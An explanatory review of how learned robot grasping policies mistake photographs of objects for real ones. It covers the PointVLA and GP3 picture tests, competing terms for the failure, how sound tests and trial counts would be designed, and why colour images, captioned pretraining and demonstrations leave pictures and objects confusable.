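# Semantic hallucination in robot grasping: when learned policies reach for pictures of objects

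## What does it mean for a robot to grasp at a picture?

Robot arms that pick things up often locate them with ordinary cameras. Suppose an arm is told to "pick up the apple" when the only apple in view is a life-size colour photograph lying on the table. The arm lowers its gripper to the middle of the photograph, closes its fingers and lifts nothing, or perhaps a creased sheet of paper. Each part of the movement would have suited a real apple. This example is invented, but *PointVLA* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behaviour in two robot control programs, which reached for laundry detergent when only a photo of it was present, displayed on a screen.

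### From a camera image to a closed gripper

A robot's policy is the learned program that turns what it senses into movements. Researchers usually write it as a function, and *When Does Language Matter?* (2026) gives a typical version, a_t = π(o_t, l). At each time step t, the policy π takes the current observation o_t (camera images, sometimes with the robot's own joint positions) and the instruction l, and outputs an action a_t, such as a set of joint velocities or a command to the gripper. The instruction stays the same throughout the task, while the observation changes as the arm moves. The table and whatever is on it affect the action only through o_t.

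A grasping system has to determine from an image which object the arm will reach for. Some systems do this in a separate step that an engineer can inspect. The robot test in *CLON* (2026), a method for locating a described object in an image, uses a very simple system of this kind. A webcam above the workspace takes a colour picture, a detector draws a box around the target, and software converts the centre of the box into a position in the workspace and sends the arm there. The movement is open-loop, so no new observation corrects it once it has started. If the detector drew its box around a photograph of an apple, the arm would reach for the photograph.

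The humanoid robot in *HERO* (2026) goes through more steps. One model draws a box around the object named in the instruction, another traces the object's outline, and a third proposes candidate grasps. The software discards candidates that fall outside the outline, then those on the far side of the object from the robot's hand. From the rest, it picks a grasp that is nearly parallel to the ground and has a high confidence score.

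Such a chain can output a short list of numbers. *Attribute-based Object Grounding and Robot Grasp Detection with Spatial Reasoning* (2025) uses five: the position (x, y) of the gripper's centre in the image, its distance z from the camera, its rotation, and the width to which it opens. The distance comes from a depth measurement at the pixel (x, y). A photograph lying on the table can supply all five numbers. Its z is the distance to the tabletop, and none of the five numbers shows whether anything stands up from the table at that point.

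A vision-language-action model, or VLA, can choose its target without a separate step. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) defines a VLA as a system that requires camera images and a natural-language instruction as inputs and directly generates control commands. This excludes programs that only select from a set of ready-made skills. Since the RT-2 model, the standard design has been to take a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text from the internet, and train it further on recordings of robots at work. DexVLA, the model that Li and colleagues extended, pairs a two-billion-parameter vision-language model, which processes the image and the instruction, with a one-billion-parameter "action expert", which turns the result into movements. The model chooses its target somewhere within those parameters and outputs a series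 of movements, with no box or outline to show which object they are meant for.

After the approach, something must trigger the fingers to close. In the simulated hand of *Steerable and Reactive Grasping Through Modular Design with a Three-Point Interface* (2026), they close when the weighted midpoint of three fingertips falls below a threshold, or when a time limit for fine adjustment runs out. Neither condition requires contact, so a real hand under the same rule could close over a photograph and go on to lift. In a VLA, the gripper command is one of the numbers the network outputs, and the network learns when to issue it from demonstrations in which there was normally something to hold.

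Whether anything in the robot's input could give the photograph away depends on the sensors. An RGB image is an ordinary colour image: each pixel holds amounts of red, green and blue, and no distance. A depth map is also a grid of pixels, but each one holds a distance from the camera. Some cameras measure those distances directly. Other systems calculate them from colour images, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ExStereo*, set out the usual calculation for two cameras mounted side by side. Software matches each point in the left image with the same point in the right image and measures how far it has shifted. This shift is the parallax between the two views, which stereo researchers call disparity. The distance is then

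Z = f · B / d,

where f is the focal length of the cameras in pixels, B the gap between them and d the disparity. Take f = 600 pixels and B = 6 centimetres, with the cameras looking straight down at a table 50 centimetres away. The tabletop has a disparity of 72 pixels. The top of a real apple 7 centimetres tall is only 43 centimetres from the cameras and has a disparity of about 84. The photographed apple has 72 all over, like the table around it.

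Once each pixel has a distance, software can place it in three-dimensional space. The resulting set of points on visible surfaces is called a point cloud.

Most VLAs work from RGB images, as Liu and colleagues note, and receive no depth map or point cloud. Adding cameras does not by itself change this, because the network passes each view separately through an encoder built for flat images. The policy in *Morphometric Imitation* (2026) instead receives only a cloud of 512 points, without colour, after software has removed the table. A photograph lying flat would presumably be removed too. But this policy's input can also miss the shape of a solid object. The glass of a wineglass returned no depth readings, so the input contained only the ping-pong balls that the experimenters had placed in the bowl. The robot still succeeded in 28 of 30 wineglass trials.

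### Pictures, reflections and empty places

In robot grasping, semantic hallucination means planning or attempting a grasp on an object that appears in the image but is not physically at that location. A system that selects a grasp on a photographed apple has made the error even if a later check stops the arm. The instruction also matters, because a robot told to pick up the photograph is correct to grasp the sheet by its edge.

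The simplest case is a picture on a flat sheet or a screen. The picture is level with the table or just above it, and the fingers have nothing with the object's shape to close around. Li and colleagues used a screen, and Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GP3*, used a sheet of paper printed with a picture of a crumpled paper ball.

A picture printed on a solid object is a harder case. A robot told to fetch an apple might reach for a juice carton with an apple on its side. Because the carton has real edges and depth, the gripper may well close on it and lift it, and a sensor in the fingers would register a firm hold. This is still semantic hallucination, because the robot went for an apple and got a box. An empty grasp, in which the gripper closes on nothing, is therefore a common sign of the failure but not part of its definition, and an experimenter who counts only empty grasps would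 miss the carton case. Packaging with pictures on it is common in shops and warehouses, yet the published tests on pictures seem to have used only flat ones.

A strict reading of the definition would include mirror reflections, because the apparent object is recognisable and cannot be held where it appears to be. But there are good reasons to treat reflections separately. A reflection comes from a real object elsewhere, changes when that object moves, and appears to lie behind the glass. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Embodied AI Fails the Mirror Test* that reflections duplicate parts of the scene at places with a known geometric relationship to it. A printed apple, by contrast, may have no original in the room. Mirror experiments are a useful comparison, partly because researchers have measured them much more carefully, but their results have not yet been shown to apply to photographs.

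A policy may also reach for a spot where nothing resembling the target is visible, for instance because the apple always stood there during training. Unlike a reach for a photograph, this grasp has no support in the image. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a related test in which a red apple was swapped for a red block at the same location. Policies frequently grasped the block, and the study attributes this to a mixture of memorised positions and poor discrimination between similar-looking things. (One policy, π0.5, did better and rejected the block in 85% of trials.) Although the test used a solid object rather than a picture or an empty spot, it bears on how to interpret tests with pictures. If a photograph lies where real apples used to lie, a policy that had memorised the position would make the same movement, so the reach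 alone would not show that the policy was responding to the photograph. An experimenter would have to move or remove the photograph to find out.

An ordinary missed grasp is different because the robot reaches for a real object and fails to hold it, either because the fingers arrive a centimetre to one side or because the object slips out. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction in *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They do not count a failed grasp as a hallucination if the gripper touched the object, which excludes slips and most cases of poor aim. This test is convenient when the target is real, but it works less well for pictures, since the fingers can touch the paper or, even more easily, the carton a picture is printed on. A more useful test for pictures is whether a small correction would have helped.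 Moving the fingers by a centimetre can be enough to pick up a real apple, but no such adjustment would let the robot pick up an apple shown in a photograph.

### An unsettled vocabulary

Robotics has no agreed name for this failure, and the names in use overlap. "Hallucination" was already used for models that produce text. *HalluScope* (2026), a study of hallucination in models that handle both images and text, defines it broadly as generated content that is inconsistent with the visual input, the accompanying text or established knowledge about the world. In *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues used "object hallucination" for captions that name objects absent from the scene.

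Li and colleagues use the same phrase, "object hallucination", for VLAs that try to grasp a photographed object, but it doesn't fit perfectly. A captioning program that named an apple when given a picture of one would be right, or nearly so, because the apple's appearance is in the image. The robot errs later, when it treats something in the image as something on the table.

Lee and colleagues use "state hallucination" for a policy that continues as if it had achieved something it has not, such as carrying an object it never picked up. Their subtype "grasp hallucination" covers a gripper that closes in free space without touching its target. Judged from the outside, a robot that closed its gripper just above the photographed apple would fit that description, and so would one that closed it too early on the way to a real apple. The label describes what the gripper did but not what, if anything,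 in the image prompted it.

Soh and Lim (2026), in *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models*, use "action hallucination" only for actions that break physical constraints, such as passing through a solid obstacle. Their broader term, "plan hallucination", also covers sequences of actions that are physically possible but miss the goal. Lowering the gripper to a photograph and closing the fingers is physically possible, so it would be a plan hallucination but not an action hallucination, unless the fingers drove into the table. The term fits only loosely, because Soh and Lim concentrate on tasks that some sequence of actions could solve, and no sequence can pick up an apple when the only apple is a photograph.

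"Phantom targeting" comes from the mirror experiments of Liu and colleagues and means acting toward an object's reflection instead of the real object. They distinguish it from "spatial mislocalization", in which the robot misjudges where a real object is. In *CLASP*, a system for grasping objects on a desk, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) attribute "spatial hallucination" to weak geometric grounding, meaning a poor connection between what a model recognises and where things are in space. Their term comes close to describing a robot that reaches for a picture, but it could equally describe a bad estimate of where a real cup is.

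"Semantic hallucination" has other meanings. *When Semantics Mislead Vision* (2025) applies it to models that misread text in photographs, giving plausible wording that does not match the letters in the image. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses it for misinterpretations of visible content, such as a claim that a walking person is running. No robotics paper appears to use the phrase for grasping at pictures, so it is a working term here. It fits reasonably well, since the policy may correctly identify what the image shows and still be wrong about what is physically there.

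## Which robots have reached for pictures, and how strong is the evidence?

Two research groups have published tests in which a robot faced a picture of an object it had learned to pick up. In both tests, policies that worked from colour images reached for the picture, while each group's own new policy did not. Each group used a single object, and nobody else appears to have repeated either test.

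### Laundry detergent on a screen

The test with photographed laundry detergent dates from March 2025. Li and colleagues used a pair of UR5e arms, a common industrial model, with two-fingered grippers. They had trained several policies to take two packs of detergent off a moving conveyor belt, put them in a box and close the box. Each arm had a camera on its wrist, and a third camera pointed down from between the arms. For the test, the group put a screen on the belt and displayed a photo of the detergent on it. The photo closely resembled the real pack from the overhead camera, though a bystander could easily have told them apart.

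The group tested five policies with the screen, three times each. OpenVLA and DexVLA are VLAs, and PointVLA is DexVLA with a point cloud added to its input. Diffusion Policy and its enlarged version, ScaleDP-1B, learn from demonstrations without a vision-language model. PointVLA passed all three trials, and the group's video shows it staying still. The other four policies failed every trial. OpenVLA and DexVLA tried to pick up the photographed detergent, and DexVLA kept trying after its gripper had closed on nothing.

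The paper does not define a pass. If a pass only required staying still, a robot that never moves would also have scored three out of three, so it matters whether PointVLA moves when the detergent is real. One of the group's clips shows it grabbing a real object, and the results of the full packing job give a better idea of how reliably it does so. PointVLA got at least one pack into the box in 9 of 11 runs. If the arms never moved in the other two runs, which is the worst case, PointVLA would stay still about 18% of the time for reasons unrelated to any photo, and three still trials in a row would happen by chance about 0.6% of the time. A general tendency not to move is therefore unlikely to explain its score.

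DexVLA also got at least one pack into the box in 9 of 11 runs. It is the most informative comparison in the experiment because the two policies share most of their design and were about equally good at the first step with real detergent. OpenVLA and Diffusion Policy did so in only 3 of 11 runs each. Their failures with the photo are less informative because neither had really learned the task.

It is harder to say whether DexVLA was reaching for the photo, because it might have lowered its gripper there whatever the screen showed. During training there had always been detergent to pick up from the belt, and the group reports no trial with a blank screen or an empty belt. In another test in the same paper, the group raised a piece of bread by putting 52 millimetres of foam under it instead of the 3 millimetres used in training, and DexVLA pushed down towards the old height. At least some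 of its movement, then, followed the demonstrations more closely than the scene in front of it. The repeated attempts at the photo do not settle the matter. A policy drawn to the photo would try again because the photo was still there, but a policy replaying a memorised movement might also try again, because the job begins with an empty gripper above the belt.

Li and colleagues conclude that PointVLA stayed still because it recognised that the space was empty, but here too there is a rival explanation: the policy might have stalled because the input was unfamiliar. Its point cloud came from the overhead depth camera, which in the picture test would have registered a low, flat surface unlike anything in the demonstrations. A glass-fronted screen may also give a depth sensor poor readings, as the wineglass did in *Morphometric Imitation*, and the point cloud would then have had a gap instead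 of a flat surface. Trials with an unfamiliar solid object in the detergent's place would help to separate recognition from a response to unfamiliar input. If PointVLA had frozen there as well, the second explanation would look more likely.

*[Paper Notes] PointVLA* (2026), a blogger's reading notes on the paper, treats the experiment as exposing a limitation of image-only models that "no amount of scale will fix", because nothing can tell real from fake without depth. Fifteen trials with one photo cannot support a claim about all such models. If "depth" means a depth sensor, the second picture test also counts against the claim, because the policy that passed used none.

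### A paper ball printed flat

In a test published in September 2025, Qian and colleagues used Mobile ALOHA, an open-source robot with two arms. They trained each policy on 100 demonstrations of picking up a crumpled paper ball from a desk and throwing it away. They then printed a picture of a paper ball and laid it flat on the desk. The picture looked the same as a real ball to the camera facing the desk. The robot also had a camera on each wrist.

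The group's policy, GP3, estimates three-dimensional shape from colour images alone. With all three cameras, GP3 did not try to grasp the printed ball, but it picked up a real ball that the group put in the same place. A version limited to one camera, GP3-S, reached for the printed ball. So did two other policies that had all three cameras: Diffusion Policy, and SPA, which uses an image encoder trained to capture spatial structure. The paper describes these outcomes in words and does not give the number of trials.

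This experiment has one clear advantage over the detergent test, because GP3 and GP3-S are the same design with different numbers of cameras. The picture was made to look right from the front, so the one-camera version's images contained little that could reveal it was only a sheet, and its failure was largely predictable. The three-camera version also had views from the wrists, which change as the arms move. Extra cameras alone were not enough, though, since SPA and Diffusion Policy had them too and still failed.

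Those two policies were poor at the original task, though. With a real paper ball and three cameras, SPA succeeded in 7 of 20 trials and Diffusion Policy in 5, against 18 for GP3 and 14 for GP3-S. Diffusion Policy succeeded 8 times with a single camera, so it seems to have made little use of the additional views. Its reach for the sheet is evidence of how that policy behaves after that training, but gives little evidence of what a capable policy with three cameras would do.

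GP3 failed in 2 of 20 trials with real balls, which also helps in judging its refusal of the printed one. Even if it had ignored the real ball both times, a single refusal of the printed ball would happen by chance only about one time in ten, and three in a row about one time in a thousand. The paper does not report the number of trials with the printed ball, so it is unclear which figure applies.

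Paper balls are also a slightly awkward choice of object, because a person asked to clear paper off a desk might reasonably throw away the printed sheet too. A robot would arguably have done the job if it picked the sheet up by its edge, but not if it closed its fingers around the middle of the picture. Testing with a photograph of a mug, for example, would avoid this problem, because the sheet itself clearly wouldn't be what the robot was supposed to fetch.

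Both groups were testing their own methods, designed the picture test to bring out an advantage of those methods, and trained the competing policies themselves. This doesn't mean the results are wrong. It is easy to see in a video whether an arm goes down towards a sheet of paper, so there is little room for generous scoring. The larger risk is selection, because a group that tries several demonstrations will tend to publish the one that worked, and readers can't tell how many objects or pictures it tried first.

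### Packaging and current benchmarks

There appears to be no controlled test of whether a robot can ignore a picture printed on a box, bag or carton. The two published results do not obviously apply to packaging, because a policy could pass both tests by avoiding flat objects and still pick up a carton with an apple printed on it when asked for an apple.

A packaging test would also be harder to score, because reaching for the printed side is often correct. In the conveyor experiment, the real target was itself a packaged product. A robot told to fetch orange juice may need the picture of oranges to find the right carton, and the same reach is an error only if the robot was told to fetch an orange. An experimenter would therefore have to test the same carton with both instructions and compare the results. The comparison would also reveal a policy that ignores its instructions, and if such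 a policy picked up the carton, that would not show that the picture had misled it. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a set of simulated tests of whether VLAs have merely memorised their tasks, a policy trained to put salad dressing in a basket did almost the same thing when the instruction was a string of random letters.

The larger benchmarks add little evidence. *Distracted Robot* (2025) examined how clutter affects robots, using distractors drawn from 61 objects in the YCB set, a standard collection of household items. It excluded any distractor that would make the instruction ambiguous, which might well have ruled out pictures of the target. Some YCB items, such as a cracker box, are real packages with printed fronts, so pictures were probably in view in some scenes. But the study's measures include collisions, failed grasps and the number of steps, none of which would show that a robot had reached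 for a picture on a box.

*RoboDojo* (2026), a benchmark with both simulated and real tasks, comes closer. In one task the robot faces a conveyor belt carrying several objects, and a board shows a picture of one of them. The robot has to lift a basket, find the pictured object on the belt and put it in the basket. The board is there as an instruction, but it also means the scene contains both an object and a picture of it, which neither picture test did. A robot would fail the task if it reached for the board, took the wrong object or dropped the right one, and the success rate alone would not separate these errors. Anyone with recordings of the failures could count the reaches towards the board, which might be the easiest new evidence to get.

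The policies that failed the picture tests are no longer new. Diffusion Policy dates from 2023, OpenVLA from 2024 and DexVLA from early 2025. More recent work has continued to use PointVLA's design, but for other purposes. *See like a Robot* (2026) compared it with several alternatives, including the newer RGB-only policy π0.5, on ordinary manipulation tasks, 24 simulated and four real. In the real tasks, with 20 trials each, the PointVLA design succeeded 46.3% of the time on average. These scores don't show how any of the policies would respond to a photograph. π0.5 is the policy that usually refused a red block lying where an apple should have been, so it might do better with pictures than DexVLA did. However, a good photograph taken from the right angle may match an apple's shape, which the block did not.

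### What a sound test would compare

A reach towards a picture has several possible causes, and an experimenter can separate them only by changing one thing at a time. The table lists five conditions, which should all use the same instruction, lighting and position on the tabletop.

| What lies at the spot | What the robot should do | What the opposite would suggest | Reported in the picture tests? |
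|---|---|---|---|
| The real object | Pick it up | The policy cannot do the task, or seldom moves | Yes, by both groups |
| A picture of the object | Leave it alone | Semantic hallucination, if the other conditions rule out simpler causes | Yes, by both groups |
| A blank card or screen of the same size | Leave it alone | The policy reaches for anything lying there | No |
| A picture of a different object | Leave it alone | The policy reaches for any picture, whatever it shows | No |
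| Nothing | Stay still | The policy is repeating a movement from training | No |

The empty condition may matter most for policies trained on a narrow task. In *LIBERO-PRO*, a policy made the motions of grasping the salad dressing even after the testers had removed it from the scene. If a photo had been lying there, a test without an empty condition would have counted this as a reach for a picture. Testers can also guard against this error by moving the picture to places where the real object never stood.

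The blank card and the picture of a different object help show what the policy responds to in the image. A policy that has learned to reach for whatever stands out will reach for a white card on a dark belt with or without a photo on it. If the arm ignores the blank card but reaches for a photo of a banana when told to pick up an apple, the policy is responding to pictures of graspable things in general. The test shows that the arm is responding to the apple's appearance only if it reaches for the apple photo and ignores the other two cards.

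Tests of policies with three-dimensional input would be more informative if they included a real object that is nearly flat, such as a sachet of sauce or a bank card. PointVLA and GP3 might have left the pictures alone because they had learned to distinguish depicted objects from real ones, or because they ignore anything that lies close to the table. A policy that ignores anything close to the table would pass every picture test but fail to pick up a sachet.

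The experimenters should also decide in advance what counts as a reach. In their mirror experiments, Liu and colleagues count an empty close-and-lift whenever the gripper closes and rises with no target in its sensing region. The same rule would suit a flat picture on a table, but it would miss an arm that stopped a centimetre above the paper. It would also miss a reach for a picture on a carton, because the gripper would come up holding the carton. Recording where the gripper was aimed would cover all of these cases.

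### How many trials are enough?

Suppose a policy reaches for a certain picture with a fixed probability p each time, and one trial does not affect the next. The chance of seeing no reach at all in n trials is (1 − p)^n. A rate so high that this chance drops below 5% is hard to reconcile with a clean record. The highest rate still compatible with the record, at 95% confidence, is therefore the solution of

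(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For PointVLA's three trials, this limit is about 63%, so a policy that reached for the photo more than half the time could still have produced the published result. Ten trials without a reach would lower the limit to about 26%, and thirty would lower it to about 9.5%. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 trials without a reach, and showing that it is below 1% would take 299.

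DexVLA failed all three of its trials. If each failure was a reach for the photo, as the paper's description suggests, the same calculation puts its true rate of reaching in that set-up at about 37% or more. The experiment is therefore decent evidence that DexVLA often reached towards the screen, whatever the cause, but much weaker evidence that PointVLA would not. Comparing the two policies directly helps only a little. If both had been equally likely to reach, and three of their six trials had ended in a reach, all three reaches would have been DexVLA's by chance one time in twenty.

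Small samples are normal in this field. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026), a benchmark for VLAs on a real robot arm, reports that real-world evaluations still use 25 or fewer runs per condition, almost always without confidence intervals or paired comparisons. It is hard to distinguish policies of similar quality with so few runs. Even 25 runs would have been a clear improvement for tests with pictures, where the only published count is three.

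Thirty clean trials with one picture of detergent put a limit on the rate only for that picture, under that lighting and at that angle. The policy might reach every time for another picture that is sharper or closer to the real object in size. Testing pictures of ten different objects three times each would give better evidence about pictures in general, although the formula would then be only approximate, because trials with the same object tend to have similar results.

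Pairing the conditions lets an experimenter learn more from a small number of trials. Liu and colleagues did this in their mirror work, matching conditions by scene layout and running 45 episodes per condition for most policies. With pictures, an experimenter could lay a photo at a marked spot, run the policy, then swap the photo for a blank card and run it again. Only pairs in which the robot reached for one and not the other are evidence about the photo's effect. If the photo made no difference, these pairs would split evenly on average, and there would be a 1 in 32 chance that the robot reached for the photo in all five of five such pairs.

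These tests would be quick by the standards of robot experiments. Five conditions with 30 trials each make 150 trials per policy, which would take five hours of robot time at two minutes a trial.

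## Why does a picture pass for an object?

A colour camera does not record depth, so a good photograph of an apple can produce almost the same image as a real one. This makes it possible for a policy to mistake the photograph for an apple, but does not explain why it does, since the image usually still contains some hint that the apple is printed. Two possible explanations concern training. The models inside VLAs learned from images whose captions used the same names for objects and pictures of objects, and the robot's demonstrations normally contained no pictures that it should have left alone. Both are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested either on a robot reaching for a picture.

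### One image, many possible scenes

The usual mathematical model of a camera is a pinhole, through which light travels in a straight line from each point in the scene to the sensor. An object of width W at distance Z then has a width in the image of

w = f · W / Z,

where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose a camera with a focal length of 600 pixels hangs 840 mm above a table and points straight down. Below it is an apple 80 mm wide and 80 mm tall, so the apple's centre is 800 mm from the camera. It spans 600 × 80 / 800 = 60 pixels. A printed disc 84 mm wide, lying on the table, spans 600 × 84 / 840 = 60 pixels too.

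A life-size print, 80 mm wide, would span about 57 pixels, roughly 5% less than the apple. This difference is of little use to a policy, because real apples vary in width by much more than that. The difference in pixels also shrinks when the image is reduced. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* notes that VLAs often reduce each camera image to something like 224 × 224 pixels to react quickly enough. If the original was 640 pixels wide, the apple would then span 21 pixels and the print 20.

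The same ambiguity affects every point in a scene. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, use the standard equations, in which a point at (x, y, z) appears in the image at

u = f · x / z + c_x and v = f · y / z + c_y,

where (c_x, c_y) is the centre of the image. Doubling x, y and z leaves u and v unchanged, as does multiplying them by any other positive number. A pixel therefore fixes the direction of a point but not its distance. For any arrangement of solid objects, some flat picture would in principle produce the same image from one camera position. A photograph taken by the overhead camera, printed at the right scale and laid in the right place, comes close to being that picture.

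A single image contains indirect evidence of depth. Rutar, Markelius and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Science-Inspired Evaluation of Core Capabilities for Object Understanding in AI*, list the depth cues that people use, including shading, cast shadows, perspective, relative size, and near objects hiding parts of far ones. But a photograph of an apple copies many of these cues. The printed apple is darker on one side, just as the real one was, and may have a printed shadow beside it.

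The photograph can be distinguished from a real apple mostly by mismatches with its surroundings. The printed shadow may fall to the left while every other shadow on the table falls to the right. Glare from a lamp may run across the apple and onto the paper around it. The edge of the sheet may be visible. The print also looks distorted from an angle. If the camera looks down at 45 degrees, a printed disc that is 60 pixels wide is only about 42 pixels high, while a real apple still looks roughly round.

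An overhead camera loses much of this evidence. It shows a flat disc as a full circle and shows almost nothing of the sides of an apple directly below it. If the main lamp is also overhead, a real apple covers most of its own shadow, so the print's lack of a proper shadow is less noticeable. Cutting out the photograph along the apple's outline would also remove the paper edge. Glare and print quality might then be the only cues left, and a low-resolution image could easily lose those.

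Rutar and colleagues also point out that depth cues depend on the wider image and are hard to use in a small region. A blue patch could be a distant wall, a nearby poster or the sky through a window. Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, found a similar weakness in networks that estimate depth from a single image. They collected 468 images of street paintings, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional, and compared each with four crops centred on the illusion. In one example, a network correctly treated a patterned stretch of road as flat when given the whole street, but as a solid obstacle when given only the patterned part.

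The group measured the false relief by adding up how sharply the estimated depth bends inside the painted area. On a flat surface, the total should be close to zero. In a control comparison, the illusions scored about 861 and edited versions without the illusion scored about 54. A robot's wrist camera might create the same problem late in an approach, when the photograph fills the view and its edges are out of frame, but apparently no one has measured this.

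Yao and colleagues tested depth networks on pictures more like those in the robot experiments. Their test images came from 72 real scenes with printed pictures, paintings on walls or floors, and videos playing on screens, and a laser-based depth camera supplied the true distances. Depth Anything V2, a widely used single-image network, was wrong by more than five pixels of disparity at about 31% of pixels, compared with 3% for RAFT-Stereo, which uses two views. The results show that even networks trained specifically to estimate depth often get it wrong when they have a single image of a picture. They don't show how often a policy would reach for a picture, because these networks don't control robots.

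Li and colleagues remark that humans easily recognise a photo of detergent as unreal and do not reach for it, which is true of adults but less consistently true of infants. *Grasping the Nature of Pictures* (DeLoache and colleagues, 1998) reported four studies in which nine-month-olds in the United States and the Ivory Coast felt pictured objects as if they were real and even tried to pick them off the page. By 19 months, children mostly pointed at the pictures instead. Later experiments suggest that fewer of the younger infants were really trying to pick anything up. *To Grasp or Not to Grasp* (Ziemer, Plumert and Pick, 2012) found that nine-month-olds mostly rubbed or patted photographs, and that only 24% directed grasping exclusively at them. When photographs and real objects were placed under glass, so that both felt the same, the infants grasped significantly more at the objects. *A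 Picture You Can Handle* (Ziemer and Snyder, 2016) reported the same result with 20 infants aged seven to ten months, who also grasped less at images on a tablet than at real objects. It cites earlier work in which young infants reached for whichever flat display looked nearer when they could use only one eye, but not when they could use both. This fits the geometry, but infants and robot policies learn so differently that the comparison is of little use for improving a policy.

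### What captioned images teach

A VLA's vision-language model learned from captioned images, and people usually write "apple" in the caption whether the image is a photo of an apple, a painting of one or a photo of a magazine page with an apple on it. The model learns to connect all of these with the same word, and training rarely requires it to distinguish a photo of a real apple from a photo of a printed one.

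*Can Modern Vision Models Understand the Difference Between an Object and a Look-alike?* (Cohen, Fetaya and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested whether CLIP can tell real things from look-alikes. CLIP is a model that measures how well images and sentences match by converting them into lists of numbers, called embeddings. The test used about 1,200 images in 16 categories, mostly animals. Around 500 showed the real thing, and 700 showed toys, statues, drawings or chance patterns that resembled it. For each image, CLIP had to choose between two descriptions, such as "A photo of a real dog" and "An image of an object that looks like a dog". The best pair of descriptions gave 81% accuracy. Other wordings did much worse, and some hardly beat the roughly 58% that would come from calling every image a look-alike.

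The embeddings contained more information than the descriptions revealed. For each category, the group subtracted the average embedding of the real images from the average embedding of the look-alikes. They averaged these differences over 15 categories and used the result to classify images in the remaining one. This method reached 88% accuracy without any description, and combining the two methods reached about 95%. CLIP therefore separates many real things from look-alikes, and in a similar way across categories.

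These figures are probably too optimistic for the photographs that matter here. They come from the cut-off that worked best of the several the group tried. More importantly, a plastic alligator or a sketch of a horse differs from the real animal in texture and detail, while a sharp, life-size photo of an apple keeps most of the apple's surface appearance. The study would need a category for photographs of photographs to show whether CLIP can tell them from photographs of real objects.

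Robots also benefit from connecting pictures with what they depict. In *RT-2*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2023) kept training their model on images and questions from the web while it learned to control a robot. The resulting policy could put an object on a particular number or icon, even though its robot demonstrations included no such task. *VLA Grounder* (2026), which rewords instructions so that a VLA can follow them more easily, includes a similar example in which the robot faces three cards and is told to "put carrot on sunrise icon".

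Training a policy to ignore pictures altogether would therefore be a mistake. The robot should recognise the sunrise on the card and put the carrot there, but it should not try to pick up a carrot printed on another card.

A pretrained model that can distinguish a picture from an object may lose that ability when it is converted into a robot policy. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* measured the effects of several common compromises with a benchmark that tests whether a model can find places in an image from a description. A model with eight billion parameters scored 27.5, and a two-billion-parameter version scored 6.0. Further training on images, text and robot data raised the smaller model's score to 29.5, but it fell to 7.5 when the model received only a single 224-pixel image. The benchmark did not test whether models can tell pictures from objects, but a policy that loses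 this much spatial detail might also miss the thin edge of a sheet of paper.

The same study found that policies often relied on superficial features such as colour, which is one of its explanations for why they grasped a red block instead of an apple. In a simulated office, policies meant to clear away rubbish sometimes reached for useful things such as a computer mouse. This test used new layouts, so a memorised position is a less likely explanation than it was for the red block. A policy that accepts anything red and roughly the right size could make the same mistake with even a poor photograph of an apple.

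*RoboSemanticBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that policies can also fail to use knowledge their pretrained models probably have. Simulated robots had to answer multiple-choice questions by picking up the block with the right answer. On simple arithmetic with four choices, π0.5 picked up a block in about 98% of episodes, but only about a third of those blocks were correct. DexVLA, which reached for the photographed detergent, picked up a block in about 64% of episodes and was right about 21% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The questions tested language and arithmetic rather than vision, so the results bear only indirectly on pictures. But they suggest that a robot may fail to act on a distinction that its underlying model can make.

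Pretraining on captioned images is probably not necessary for the error, because Diffusion Policy failed both picture tests without it. However, that policy was also poor at the original tasks. A better test would be to train the same policy twice on the same demonstrations, once starting from a pretrained vision-language model and once from random weights, and compare how often each version reached for photographs. The second version might need many more demonstrations to perform well enough for a fair comparison.

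### What demonstrations leave out

A robot policy usually learns by imitation. A person operates the robot to pick up an apple many times, and training adjusts the policy's parameters, θ, to make the operator's actions more likely. In a simple form, training minimises the loss

L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a_t | o_t, l),

where π_θ(a_t | o_t, l) is the probability that the policy gives to the operator's action a_t, given the observation o_t and instruction l. The average covers only the situations in the demonstrations.

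Operators teach a robot to pick up apples by demonstrating with real ones. If two policies behave identically with those apples, they have the same training loss, even if one would also reach for a photograph of an apple. The training data therefore don't favour the policy that would ignore the photograph, and the robot's behaviour depends on how the network responds to images outside the demonstrations. If a photograph produces nearly the same input as an apple, the network will probably produce nearly the same movement.

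This argument is an inference, since no published study seems to have compared policies trained with and without pictures they should ignore. Related failures fit it well. In a test with a real robot arm, *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning* trained π0.5 on 100 demonstrations of putting fruit into a basket. When the lemon was already in the basket, the robot correctly stayed still. When there was no lemon at all, it grasped another object if one was on the table, and otherwise froze or closed its gripper on air. Successful demonstrations end with the lemon in the basket, so they showed the policy when to stop, but none showed it a scene with the lemon missing. *LIBERO-PRO* similarly reports that its policy grasped at missing salad dressing, and attributes this to the policy not checking visually that the object was there.

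Yu and colleagues make the argument more generally. A demonstration shows the robot a successful movement, but the loss rarely requires the policy to represent why that movement was correct. A policy trained to pick up apples could learn to look for a solid round fruit, a red patch or a familiar place on the table. If all three always occur together in the demonstrations, any one of them is enough to reproduce the movement.

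But the gap in the demonstrations cannot be the whole explanation. PointVLA apparently had no training on pictures either, yet it stayed still in front of the photo. Its three trials are modest evidence, but they suggest that missing examples matter most when the policy's input contains little else to distinguish a picture from an object.

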